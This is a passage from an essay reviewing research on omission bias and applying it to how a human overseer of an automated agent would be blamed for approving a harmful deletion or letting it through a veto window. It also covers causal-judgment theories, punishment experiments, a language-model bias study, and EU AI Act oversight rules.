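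Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data in which the bias did appear "with appropriate methods". They also found a small preference for whatever is normal, which could not account for the result. They conceded that some participants had an action bias, and that the distinction between acting and not acting may not be what drives the omission bias, since most of it seemed to depend on whether a person causes harm directly. But they argued that the omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

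Both sides could be right, because they defend different claims. Connolly and Reb have good evidence that most people aren't reluctant to vaccinate, but this doesn't contradict the claim that some people are, or that observers judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. In their 1994 article, Baron and Ritov distinguished judgments of equal harm from what they call a "reversal", in which someone prefers the more harmful option because it requires no act. A person can show the bias in judgment without reversing, and reversals were rare in the experiment with the infected patient. So the criticism weakens the case for a bias in choice far more than the case for a bias in judgment. The weaker effect for decisions in the meta-analysis fits this reading.

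Later work on parents supports the argument about a minority. According to *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias trusted medical providers less and gave vaccination a lower priority. These are correlations, so distrust of doctors might lead to the bias rather than result from it. Still, they suggest that a bias with little effect on the average can matter for the children of the parents who have it most strongly.

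### People who would rather act

An action bias is the opposite of an omission bias, making harm by silence seem worse than equal harm by acting. An overseer with an omission bias would let a deletion through in a veto window but block it at an approval gate, while one with an action bias would do the reverse. A company could test its overseers and find no bias on average because the two biases cancel out, even though individual overseers are biased.

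*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that separates these tendencies. In one scenario, a friend can euthanise a badly injured deer. In one version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, and the question is whether to object. The two versions differ in the same way as the gate and the window. Anyone who answers no both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, so the answers reflect a preference for doing nothing rather than a view about the deer. Answering yes both times shows an action bias, while answering yes to one and no to the other shows a consistent view about whether the deer should be euthanised.

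Lee and colleagues tested eight language models, not people. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, had an omission bias in 55% of the 218 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had one in only 6%. But Gemini also had an action bias in 23%, the highest rate of all eight, so a low rate of omission bias doesn't mean that a model's judgment is balanced. The rates would be lower in ordinary situations, because the researchers selected scenarios on which different moral theories disagree. Across the models, omission bias averaged about 30% in these scenarios and 12% in a sample of those they rejected. The same paired questions would work well for testing human overseers.

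*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models. In a set of more realistic dilemmas, the human participants had no omission bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The main study's dilemmas set harms and benefits against moral rules, so its results don't compare directly with the meta-analysis, which excluded trolley dilemmas and stories where the harm falls on different people. Even so, the results are another reason to expect little bias in many choices.

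### Using the figures for a missed veto

None of the studies in the meta-analysis is known to involve an automated agent, so the average of 0.45 is only a starting guess about Dana, and it applies to only some of her endings. If people see her click on Approve as an ordinary commission and her silence in the veto window as an ordinary omission, a randomly chosen person judging ending A will be harsher than one judging ending B about 62% of the time. Estimates that compare separate groups fit her case best because her manager will see only one ending. Her responsibility for the drive is a reason to expect a smaller gap, and the effect varies so much between studies that it would not be surprising to find no gap at all.

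The evidence for the comparison between C and B is weaker, because John's recommendation and Ellen's lie both change what happens, while Dana's click on "Let it run" changes nothing. Like the original experiments, the replication gives little guidance on ending D.

Participants condemned silence heavily, rating John's 67 out of 100 for immorality and Ellen's 65 on average, though they condemned the talkers more. The effect therefore doesn't mean that people will excuse Dana. Her more innocent motive should lower her rating, but these experiments can't show by how much.

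The 0.45 figure also does not measure how often an overseer would let the time run out. Letting it run out is a choice, and the pooled effect for choices is weaker and the evidence more contested. A group average would hide any overseers who lean strongly towards acting or towards silence.

An experiment comparing endings A and B would be simple to run, but the number of participants needed depends on which estimate of the effect is right. Researchers would need about 80 participants per ending for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.45, and about 800 per ending if the true effect is 0.14.

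## Cause, indirect harm and duty

How far apart people would place endings A and B depends on why they are lenient about omissions. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) list three common explanations and see some evidence for each: omissions seem to cause less, they seem less intentional, and they usually break no rule. Dana's job makes no obvious difference if people excuse silence because it seems to cause little, but it could remove the excuse if their reason is that silence usually breaks no rule.

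### Omissions seem to cause less

Most of the students who showed the bias in the tennis story in 1991 said that John was more of a cause when he spoke than when he kept quiet. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, saw two problems with treating these answers as an explanation of the bias. People often can't tell why they judge as they do. Disapproval can also come first and lead people to see someone as more of a cause. In an experiment by Alicke (1992), people held a driver more responsible for causing a crash on a slick road if he was racing home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present.

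Cushman and Young therefore compared stories about harm with stories in which nobody did anything wrong. In one harmful story, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car. If he slows down, the five will die, but if he doesn't, the cord will knock a climber off a cliff. He keeps going. In the matching omission, the climber is already about to fall and could save himself by grabbing the cord only if the driver slowed down. In the harmless versions, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is merely late for the theatre.

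Twenty people judged six pairs of harmful stories like this one, and twenty others judged six harmless pairs. The table shows how much higher the action scored than the omission on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Harmful stories | Harmless stories |
|---|---|---|
| Role in causing the outcome | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| Intention to bring it about | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Wrongness | 0.84 | about 0 |

People rate knocking a rock off a cliff as more of a cause of its fall than failing to block it, even when nobody cares about the rock. The gap in causation ratings was as wide for rocks as for climbers, so disapproval of the driver can't have produced it. The gap in intention ratings was half as wide in the harmless stories, which suggests that disapproval accounts for part of it. The effect sizes for causation (*d* = 1.66 and 1.40) aren't comparable with the 0.45 from the meta-analysis, because each person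 rated both versions.

None of this shows that people are lenient because omissions seem less like causes of harm. Cushman and Young tested that by including failed attempts. If a man rolls a bowling ball at a baby and misses, he has caused no harm, so a failed attempt by acting and a failed attempt by standing back don't differ in causation. Five hundred people read stories online, including one about a burglar who either knocks a barrel towards a bystander or doesn't stop it from falling. When the harm was deliberate and the plan worked, people rated the action 0.17 points worse than the omission. When the harm was an accident, they rated the action 0.32 points worse. When the plan failed, they rated the omission 0.29 points worse than the action.

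The pattern fits the causal explanation, but the differences are tiny and the key test only just reached the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.033). The 0.17 is also a reason for caution about applying the bias to every kind of wrongdoing. Cushman and Young suggest that people may have condemned the burglar about equally whatever he did, because he was so obviously selfish.

In their last experiment, Cushman and Young had participants judge punishment as well as wrongness. Punishment depends more on what a person caused. If two people drive drunk and one hits a tree while the other kills a child, people think both behaved about equally wrongly but want to punish the second far more. So if people judge omissions less harshly because omissions seem to cause less, the gap between acts and omissions should be wider for punishment than for wrongness. The gap was 1.34 points for punishment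 and 0.97 for wrongness, and it was wider for punishment in all six pairs. Cushman and Young concede that participants may simply have been copying the law, which also punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions.

If the causal explanation is right, Dana's manager should distinguish more sharply between A and B when choosing a sanction than when judging how badly she behaved. Much of that distinction should disappear if someone finds a backup and the company loses nothing.

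### Why an action looks more like a cause

One possible reason is physical. Knocking a rock transfers force to it, and leaving it alone doesn't. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, offer a different reason, which concerns the alternatives people imagine:

1. To decide whether something caused an outcome, people imagine that it hadn't happened and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred.
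2. They find some alternatives easier to imagine than others. In particular, they more readily imagine a person not doing what she did than doing something she didn't do.
3. After an action, they therefore tend to notice that the outcome depended on it. After an inaction they often don't make the comparison, so they overlook the dependence.

Both reasons predict that actions will usually seem more causal. They differ when an outcome has two causes and either would have been enough. Henne and colleagues rely here on a theory by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), which in simplified form says

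causal strength = *p* × *N* + (1 − *p*) × *S*.

Here *p* is the chance that someone imagines the event not happening. *N* is 1 if the outcome would not have occurred without the event, and 0 if it would have occurred anyway. *S* is how reliably the event would produce the outcome if other circumstances varied. When the outcome needs two events together, *N* is 1 and *S* is less than 1, so causal strength rises with *p*. When either event is enough, *N* is 0 and *S* is 1, so causal strength is 1 − *p*, which falls as *p* rises. Since *p* is higher for actions, an action should look like less of a cause than an inaction whenever something else would have produced the outcome anyway.

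Henne and colleagues tested this with stories such as one about Ned's motorboat, which starts if its motor is in the lock position when he turns the key. Ned either puts the motor in that position or finds it there and leaves it. On a seven-point scale, people agreed more that the boat started because he changed the position (6.25) than because he didn't change it (5.75). Other participants read versions with a second sufficient cause. Now the boat also starts if the gear is in neutral, which it is. Agreement fell to 2.72 for changing the position and to 4.11 for leaving it, so the order reversed. Each of these experiments had 806 participants. A third, with 1,695 people and new stories, compared the two arrangements directly:

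| What the outcome needed | Acting | Not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| Either condition | 3.26 | 4.50 |

Force can't explain the reversal, because leaving a motor alone transfers no force, no matter how many other ways the boat could start. But the evidence that imagined alternatives explain it is indirect. When Henne and colleagues asked people how relevant the alternatives were, the answers didn't differ between actions and inactions. People may pick out alternatives without being aware of it, or the theory may predict the reversal correctly but explain it incorrectly.

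In endings A and B, the loss depends on both the agent and Dana, so people should see her click as slightly more of a cause than her silence. In the experiments, the difference was less than a point, and silence still scored above 5 out of 7. According to *Marbles in Inaction*, by Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, whether an omission seems causal also depends on what acting would have achieved. With a working stop button, there is little doubt that pressing it would have prevented the loss.

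Adding a second overseer could reverse the comparison between approving and staying silent. Suppose the agent at the gate needs only one of two approvals, and both overseers approve. The records would have been lost even if Dana had refused. Now suppose that either overseer can stop the agent during a veto window, and both stay silent. Dana could have saved the records by pressing stop. If people judge overseers as they judged the stories in the table, they will see Dana's approval as much less of a cause than her silence (the stories' ratings were 3.26 and 5.51). Henne and colleagues expect moral judgments to reverse in such cases too, but they didn't test this, and their stories didn't include overseers.

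### Omissions seem less deliberate

A person who does nothing may not have decided anything. Kordes-de Vaal (1996), in *Intention and the omission bias*, calls omissions "nondecisions". In three experiments, she gave people either the commission or the omission version of several scenarios. They rated the person's immorality, or in some cases anger instead, and then the person's intention, causal role and responsibility. Like Cushman and Young later, she didn't ask people to justify their answers, because she doubted that they could observe their own reasoning. Her results suggest that people see an omission as causing less, so they see its outcome as less intended and therefore judge it less harshly.

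On this view, intention is a link in the causal explanation, not an alternative to it. Later evidence suggests that the link is fairly weak. In the harmless stories about rocks, the gap between actions and omissions was about a third as large for intention as for causation. When Cushman and Young removed intention by making the harm accidental, people still judged actions slightly more harshly than omissions. In the 2020 replication of the tennis and accident stories, there was also little for perceived intent to explain. *The omission strategy* points out that uncertainty about other people's intentions can't explain why someone prefers omissions in her own choices, since she knows what she intends.

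However, experiments probably understate the role of intention in real cases, because their stories usually state what the person knew and wanted. Dana's manager would have to work that out. Unless the system records whether she opened the notice, the manager can't tell ending B, in which she sees the danger, from ending D, in which she doesn't. That uncertainty helps Dana in B, even if everyone would condemn her silence if they knew it was deliberate.

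### Omissions usually break no rule

Ellen breaks a well-known rule against lying if she falsely tells the police that Peter ran the stop sign, but it is less clear that she breaks any rule if she says nothing. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that the earlier research is flawed because it compares acts that clearly break a rule with omissions that may not. When they wrote new cases in which the act and the omission violated equivalent rules, the difference in judgment disappeared, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm. They conclude that people have no basic tendency to excuse omissions, and doubt that perceived causation explains the leniency.

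This would be decisive if we knew the rules were equivalent, but there is no independent way to weigh a rule that requires an action against one that forbids an action. The conclusion about causation also seems too strong, because people saw a causal difference between hitting a rock and failing to block it even when no rule applied to either.

Handfield and colleagues looked for the influence of rules in a game with real money. Each group had five players, whose roles changed from round to round. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Two others could then press a green button to restore the victim's money, which cost them 40 units in total. If neither did, a bystander proposed fines for the player who had pressed red and for the two who had not pressed green, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal. Punishing also cost the bystander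 and the victim money. In the other version, two players had red buttons and one had a green button.

Among the 210 participants in the first study, bystanders fined actions more heavily than omissions on average, but of the 110 people who proposed any punishment, 86 fined someone at least once for failing to press green. Afterwards, 51% of participants said it was fairer to punish the action, 30% saw no difference, and 19% said it was fairer to punish the omission. These opinions predicted the fines. According to the researchers' statistical model, a person who most strongly favoured punishing the action would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an action than an omission, while someone who saw no difference would spend 0.6 units more.

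That fits the idea that people punish according to the rules they accept, though participants may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had already done. A second study, with 138 people, also asked about causation. Participants rated pressing red as more of a cause than not pressing green (5.3 against 4.4 out of 7), but this difference did not reliably predict their fines, and this time neither did their views on fairness. The study had only 23 groups to compare, which was too few to favour either explanation.

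Handfield and colleagues also tested a practical reason for having more rules against actions than against omissions. If one person drops litter on a beach, everyone else there fails to pick it up, and it is easier to punish the one who dropped it. Bystanders spent about half a unit less on punishing each person when two people shared the same kind of responsibility, but this effect was only about half as large as that of acting versus not acting. The practical reason doesn't apply to a missed veto, because the company has appointed one person to watch the agent and only that person could be punished for failing to stop it.

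Rules and causes are hard to separate because breaking a rule makes someone look more like a cause. If a neighbour promises to water some plants and they die, people blame the neighbour, even though everyone else also failed to water them. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) discusses how people select one omission from so many, and Handfield and colleagues cite its evidence that broken promises help determine which one they select. Expectations even affect which absences people call omissions. According to *Omissions and expectation* (Willemsen, 2018), speakers of German, French, Italian or Polish count a friend's failure to come as an omission, but not a stranger's. Dana's silence is an omission in this stricter sense too, because her colleagues expected her to speak up.

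### Harm done through an agent

In ending A, Dana lets an agent delete the records rather than deleting them herself, and people tend to judge indirect harm less harshly than direct harm. Ziano and colleagues illustrate the difference with Ann, who can hurt Bob either by pushing him off a swing or by sawing through the branch that holds it up.

Royzman and Baron (2002) had studied less obvious cases. In one, a man who runs a transplant list wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next liver. He can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In another, a parasite threatens a zoo that shelters 200 species. The keeper can wipe out the five species in which the parasite breeds, or poison the parasite and wipe out five species as a side effect. The consequences are the same either way, but more people condemned the direct option.

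The *d* of about 0.46 for this effect combines the replications with Royzman and Baron's original, stronger result. Among the 314 Americans in one replication, *d* was only 0.24 for the transplant story and 0.36 for the zoo story. In the transplant story, the share of people who thought the direct option worse was 15 percentage points higher than the share who thought the indirect option worse. In the zoo story, the difference was 26 points. The other replication found stronger effects, but its participants were 46 psychology students in Hong Kong.

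*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) studied harm that people do through somebody else. Participants were more lenient when they judged a single case, as Dana's manager will, than when they compared two. That leniency may disappear with a little reflection, though, because Dana knew what the agent would do and could have prevented it.

Suppose people add one amount of blame for acting and another for harming directly. If Dana deleted the folder by hand, she would incur both. If she approves the deletion, she incurs only the blame for acting, because the agent does the deleting. If she lets the timer run out, she incurs neither. Approving the deletion is therefore closer in blame to staying silent than deleting the folder by hand would be.

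The extra blame for acting may also be smaller when harm is indirect. Royzman and Baron found this in a third study, with 69 participants, and took it as evidence that people condemn actions because actions cause harm directly. Ziano and colleagues didn't repeat that study, and Cushman and Young dispute the interpretation. The indirect harms in Royzman and Baron's study were side effects of pursuing another goal. In Cushman and Young's harmless stories, people judged that a person caused side effects just as much as outcomes that were a means to the goal, but intended them less, by 1.15 points out of 7. So the smaller gap could be due to perceived intention.

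The dispute hardly matters in Dana's case, because the agent causes the loss of the records and the loss is also a side effect of freeing up space. On either interpretation, people should give less weight to the difference between approving the loss and allowing it.

The gap may not be much smaller than in the classic experiments, however, because their stories were already indirect. John recommends a dressing that contains pepper, but Ivan orders it himself, and Ellen's lie works only if the police believe it. The replication still found a *d* of about 0.45. Dana is one step further removed than John, who thinks of his own scheme, because the agent chooses the folders before Dana sees them. The gap between A and B therefore seems likely to be somewhat below 0.45, but not close to zero.

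### What the job of overseer changes

Dana's duty could narrow the gap further. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied how close the wrongdoer was to the victim, such as friends or strangers, and whether the wrongdoer was the victim's superior or equal. Handfield and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that the difference between acts and omissions is smaller for people in responsible roles, whom participants condemned to a similar degree for either. They add that this holds in at least some cultures.

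One could apply this to an overseer as follows:

- People are lenient about omissions because omissions usually break no duty.
- Appointing Dana as overseer gives her a duty to stop harmful deletions.
- This duty makes her silence look worse by more than it makes her approval look worse.
- Her appointment therefore narrows the gap between A and B.

The claim about leniency is only partly true. The money game and the experiments with equivalent rules support it, but the rocks case shows that omissions seem less causal even where no duty exists. A duty could also reduce that causal difference, since the neighbour who promised to water the plants and didn't seems to have caused their death. It is unknown how much of the difference would remain.

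Whether the appointment creates a duty depends on what the company has asked Dana to do. If her manager told her to read every notice and gave her time to do so, few people would doubt that she had a duty. If a colleague merely added her address to a list of recipients, the duty is much less clear. Advice like Google's, that users needn't babysit Jules, weakens the case further.

The comparison with approval is the most doubtful part, because Dana has the same duty at the gate whether she approves the deletion or stays silent. Suppose people would give a bystander 62 points of blame for approving it and 50 for staying silent. If being the overseer adds 20 points to both, Dana gets 82 and 70. People judge her silence much more harshly than a bystander's, but the gap between approval and silence is still 12 points. The gap narrows only if the duty adds more blame to silence than to approval.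 That might happen because approval already broke a rule against doing harm, or because blame for approval was already close to the top of the scale.

Haidt and Baron's results suggest that responsible roles narrow the gap, while the findings in the meta-analysis conflict. But the roles they studied linked the wrongdoer to the victim. A friend owes something to the person she harms, whereas Dana's duty is mainly to her employer, and she may never have met the customers whose records she lost. People might see her silence as poor work rather than a wrong done to anyone. An experiment could settle this by giving all participants the same ending but describing Dana to some as the appointed overseer and to others as an employee who happened to see the notice.

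### When silence is a crime

Criminal law draws a similar line. As Cushman and Young point out, American law has general prohibitions on causing harm by acting, but none as general on letting harm happen. It usually punishes an omission only if the person had a legal duty to act. Parents have such a duty towards their children, and employers have some duties towards their employees. A duty can also come from a statute, a contract, taking charge of someone helpless, or having created the danger. Some countries, including France and Germany, also punish people who fail to help a stranger in an emergency when they could do so safely.

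The defendant in the English case *R v Pittwood* (1902) had a job like Dana's. A railway company paid him to keep the gate at a level crossing shut when trains were due. He left it open and went to lunch, and a train hit a hay cart on the crossing and killed a man. Pittwood's lawyers argued that his contract gave him a duty only to the railway company, not to people using the road. The court rejected this and convicted him of manslaughter.

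A passer-by who noticed the open gate and walked on would have committed no crime. Pittwood was guilty because of his job, even though his contract was with someone other than the victim. In law, at least, that weakens the suggestion that Dana's duty matters only to her employer. It doesn't make her a criminal, because losing a company's files through inattention is normally a matter for the employer or a civil court. The law also doesn't show that people would judge her silence as harshly as her approval, because a court can give a lighter sentence for an omission than for an act, even when a duty makes the omission punishable.

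### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.

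Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The organisations must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

Article 14 requires an approval gate in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not generally specify what should happen if the overseer is silent. A veto window could in principle be enough for these systems if it gives the overseer a real chance to understand the planned action and stop it, which would often take more than thirty seconds.

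The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. It moves the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

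An agent that tidies a shared drive would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so Dana's company could ignore both articles. Where they do apply, they bind the developer and the organisation, not the individual overseer, so an overseer who fails to veto a harmful action doesn't herself break Article 26. Her employer may have broken it if she had no training, no authority to stop the system or too little time to read its notices.

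## Letting a timer run out and pressing a button that changes nothing

To hold Dana to her duty, her manager needs some idea of what she did, and silence tends to leave no evidence. The psychologist Peter DeScioli and his colleagues think this lack of evidence explains much of people's leniency towards omissions. In 2011 they published two sets of experiments that resemble a veto window more closely than the stories about salad dressing and trains do. In one, a player lets a timer run out, as Dana does in ending B, and in the other, a man presses a button that changes nothing, as she does in ending C.

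### A dollar and fifteen seconds

For *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban recruited 225 people online for a game in which one player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another player, the taker, had 15 seconds to click to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker clicked neither, a program named Auto-transfer took the whole dollar from the owner and gave the taker 85 cents. Letting the time run out was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

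Some takers faced no risk of punishment. Others knew that, depending on what they did, a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from their earnings at no personal cost.

| What the taker did | Taker gets | Owner keeps | Share of takers, no punisher | Share of takers, with punisher | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 10 cents | 10¢ | 90¢ | 8% | 3% | 2.8¢ |
| Took 90 cents | 90¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 46% | 20.8¢ |
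| Let the time run out | 85¢ | 0¢ | 28% | 51% | 14.4¢ |

With a punisher in the game, timeouts rose from 28% to 51%. In a second experiment with 186 people, where takers could also split the dollar evenly, timeouts rose from 21% without a punisher to 49% with one. Each group had about 45 takers in the first experiment and 35 in the second, so the true rise could be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 40.

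Punishers deducted less for a timeout than for taking 90 cents, by about 6 cents in the first experiment and 8 cents in the second. Dividing these gaps by the spread of the deductions gives effect sizes of roughly 0.5 and 0.6. Both are slightly above the 0.45 for stories, even though the omission here did more harm than the act.

The threat of punishment didn't protect the owners. Based on the shares in the table, they kept an average of about 14 cents when takers couldn't be punished and 7 cents when they could. In the second experiment, the average was 25.5 cents without punishment and 16.8 cents with it, partly because fewer takers chose the even split when they could be punished. These averages are as rough as the shares behind them, but they suggest that holding people to account mainly for what they visibly do can leave the victim worse off.

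The DeScioli team also ran a follow-up to each experiment, in which the only way to get 85 cents and leave the owner nothing was to choose that split. Between 6% and 16% of takers did, and a punisher's presence made no reliable difference. Punishers deducted more for this choice than for taking 90 cents: 29.9 cents against 18.7 in the first follow-up, and 27.4 against 22.7 in the second. The same outcome thus cost takers roughly twice as much when they clicked on it as when the clock produced it. (The 29.9 is odd. The reported spread of 8.3 cents around it would be impossible with a limit of 30 cents, so the limit may have been higher in the follow-up.)

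The click also looks like spite, though, because someone who picks 85 cents when 90 is on offer gives up 5 cents to make sure the owner gets nothing. Some of the extra punishment was probably for that, and that part wouldn't carry over to Dana, who doesn't pay to hurt anyone when she clicks "Let it run".

Punishers rated a timeout less wrong than taking 90 cents (4.3 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), but owners rated the two about the same (4.4 and 4.6, a difference that could easily be chance). The second experiment had the same pattern. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban suggest that victims look at what they lost, not at how they lost it. Dana's manager is partly a victim too, because the company has lost its records, and so may be less lenient about Dana's silence than a stranger who reads about it. However, *Status Quo Effects in Fairness Games*, by Cox, Servatka and Vadovic, reports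 three experiments in which the affected players could respond to what the first player had done, and those players did treat acts and omissions differently.

### Did the takers mean to run out the clock?

In a 2011 blog post, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?*, Jonathan Baron objected that a taker in the timer game might let the time run out through inattention, confusion or difficulty in deciding. If punishers thought so, they were right to deduct less, since nearly everyone agrees that accidents deserve milder punishment. The experiments didn't check whether punishers saw the two choices as equally intentional, whereas Baron and his co-authors had worked hard in 1991 to make the intentions equal.

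Later evidence suggests that many takers were simply slow. For *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, Gärtner and Sandberg ran three experiments with timers. In the two online ones, players chose between 70 cents each and a selfish split of $1.05 for themselves and 5 cents for somebody else. Some players could get the selfish split by doing nothing, but only 6% did so when the timer ran for 40 seconds, and 5% when it ran for 20. In the DeScioli team's games, 28% and 21% of takers timed out when nobody could punish them, even though it cost them 5 cents. Those takers saw the exact amounts only when their 15 seconds began. When Gärtner and Sandberg gave 16 people a similar choice with no time limit, the choice took them 12 seconds on average and up to 22.

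Timeouts roughly doubled when a punisher was present. Slowness could explain this only if the prospect of punishment made takers hesitate, which it may have, since they had more to think about in the same 15 seconds.

Gärtner and Sandberg also compared players who could get the selfish split by waiting with players who had to press a button to confirm it. With a 40-second timer, 56% of the first group and 58% of the second ended up with the selfish split. With 20 seconds, the shares were 48% and 46%. The laboratory experiment, with 400 people, found no reliable difference either. Nobody could be punished in these experiments, so the results fit the idea that people use silence to avoid punishment. Gärtner and Sandberg leave open whether people would prefer silence if someone could punish them, after accounting for the pull of the default option. In the timer game, the timeout was both silent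 and the default.

### A mistake or a strategy

Psychologists have often explained the preference for omissions as a mistake, according to *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about the timer game. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban call it a strategy. Observers punish omissions less, so people who expect to be judged benefit from choosing them. The researchers argue that if timeouts were errors, takers would have no reason to let the timer run out more often when a punisher joins the game.

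Takers who ran out the clock earned only slightly more, keeping 70.6 cents after the average deduction, compared with 69.2 for those who took 90. Players guessed afterwards that most punishers would deduct 21 cents for a timeout and 23 for taking 90, which would leave the taker with 64 cents and 67 cents respectively. Someone who believed this and wanted the most money should have taken the 90 cents. Perhaps takers minded disapproval more than losing a few cents, or perhaps they had a sense of what punishers do that they couldn't put into numbers. The game is better evidence that the threat of punishment changes what people do than that people calculate which choice will earn them the most.

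Baron has other objections to the strategic account. He argues that parents are more likely to get into trouble for refusing a vaccine than for accepting one, yet studies have found an omission bias in vaccination decisions. Connolly and Reb's evidence that most people aren't reluctant to vaccinate weakens this example, but even a reluctant minority is hard to explain by fear of punishment. Baron also notes that the game can't measure a bias in the absence of punishment, because the timeout was worse for both players than the act.

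Baron's most important objection is that even if people choose omissions only because others punish omissions less, the others' leniency still needs an explanation. He doesn't see how to give one "without assuming some bias somewhere in the system". DeScioli published a possible answer soon afterward.

### The button marked "Maintain Route"

DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban propose in *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) that people judge omissions mildly because omissions leave little material evidence of wrongdoing. Accusing someone is risky without other people's support, and people are more likely to support an accusation when there is evidence for it. On this view, people should no longer judge a harmful omission more mildly than a harmful act when physical evidence proves that the person chose it.

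Kurzban describes a test of this in *Fun With Causality and Morality*. A train is heading for a person on the track, and a control room has three buttons. One diverts the train to a sidetrack and saves the person. Another diverts it to a sidetrack that only delays the death by a few moments. The third is labelled "Maintain Route" and does nothing.

People who read about a man who pressed "Maintain Route", a button that changed nothing, thought he should spend about 22 years in jail. They gave the same sentence to someone who diverted a train from a harmless path and killed a person, but only a few years to someone who pressed no button.

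Neither the man at the useless button nor the bystander changed the train's course, so theories that explain leniency by causation don't obviously explain why people would judge them differently. Participants don't seem to have been applying the law either, since neither man had a legal duty to rescue anyone.

It is less clear that evidence made the difference, because pressing the button also shows that the man made a choice. A bystander who does nothing may have frozen in panic or failed to understand the controls, but someone who presses "Maintain Route" has read the labels and picked the one that means death. Baron could reply that the button makes the harm look more intentional, and that people are right to respond to that. The prediction for Dana is the same either way, because clicking "Let it run" leaves a trace and shows that she made up her mind.

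The theory also only partly answers Baron's question about the punishers. People who read that a bystander saw the danger and stood still already know what he did, and they lose nothing by rating him. If they go easy on him because accusations like this are usually hard to prove, they are following a sensible habit where the reason for it doesn't apply, which is very close to what Spranca and colleagues meant by a bias.

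### When everyone knows it was a choice

DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, found that leniency toward omissions mostly persists even when the person clearly chose to do nothing. This suggests that doubt about that choice isn't the only source of leniency. They wrote pairs of stories about twelve offences, from littering to cannibalism, and made each omission plainly foreseen and voluntary. In one omission, a man is having sex with his wife when another couple joins in, and he stays.

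The 151 students rated the omission as less wrong than the act for eleven of the twelve offences. For the theft of $20, the average ratings were 5.0 for the omission and 10.0 for the act, on a scale where 1 stood for a noise disturbance and 10 for an injury with a lead pipe. Students who read the omission stories first distinguished between omission and act for all twelve offences, while those who read the act stories first did so for only eight.

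The characters in these stories didn't press a button to announce that they were doing nothing. So a narrow version of the evidence theory could still be true, in which observers stop being lenient when there is a physical trace, but not when they are merely certain themselves. It would be odd, though, if people cared so much about proof of something they already knew.

The money game by Handfield and colleagues comes closer to an omission that leaves a record. Players couldn't run out of time to press green and restore the victim's money, so anyone who didn't press it had decided not to, and the whole group learned what each player had done. In the first study, bystanders who could punish both the players who had pressed red and those who hadn't pressed green proposed fines for both in about 35% of cases. In 11% to 15% of cases, depending on the version, they fined only the players who had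 pressed red, and in 5% they fined only those who hadn't pressed green. Handfield and colleagues had expected far fewer fines for omissions, and they suggest that there may have been so many partly because the choice was visible.

But visibility didn't remove the gap. In the second study, two players had red buttons and two had green ones. Bystanders fined only the red players in 28% of cases and only the green players in 5%. The average punishment was 4.2 units for pressing red and 1.2 for not pressing green. All 23 groups punished pressing red more heavily.

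Two features of the game suggest that the gap would be smaller in a veto window. Rescuing the victim cost a player as much as 40 units, whereas Dana gives up nothing by pressing stop in the original deletion case. People may condemn an overseer for not pressing a button even if they excuse someone for not paying to help a stranger. The red players also moved first and made a profit, so they looked like the source of the trouble.

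The 1991 test didn't vary whether an omission left proof of a choice, so its finding that detectability mattered little doesn't rule out that such proof affects how people judge omissions. A person can think hidden theft is as bad as open theft and still want proof of a choice before condemning someone for doing nothing.

### A record of what Dana saw

Without a record of who opened the notice, the manager can't tell ending B from ending D. The timer game suggests that an outsider would punish Dana less for staying silent than for clicking Approve.

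If the system logs that Dana opened the notice, she can't say that she never saw it. But the log doesn't prove that she chose to let the deletion happen, because she might have opened the notice and then taken a phone call. The stories about twelve offences and the money game suggest that people would still judge ending B more mildly than ending A, even if Dana admitted reading the list and deciding to wait. A "seen" mark should therefore reduce this leniency, but probably not eliminate it.

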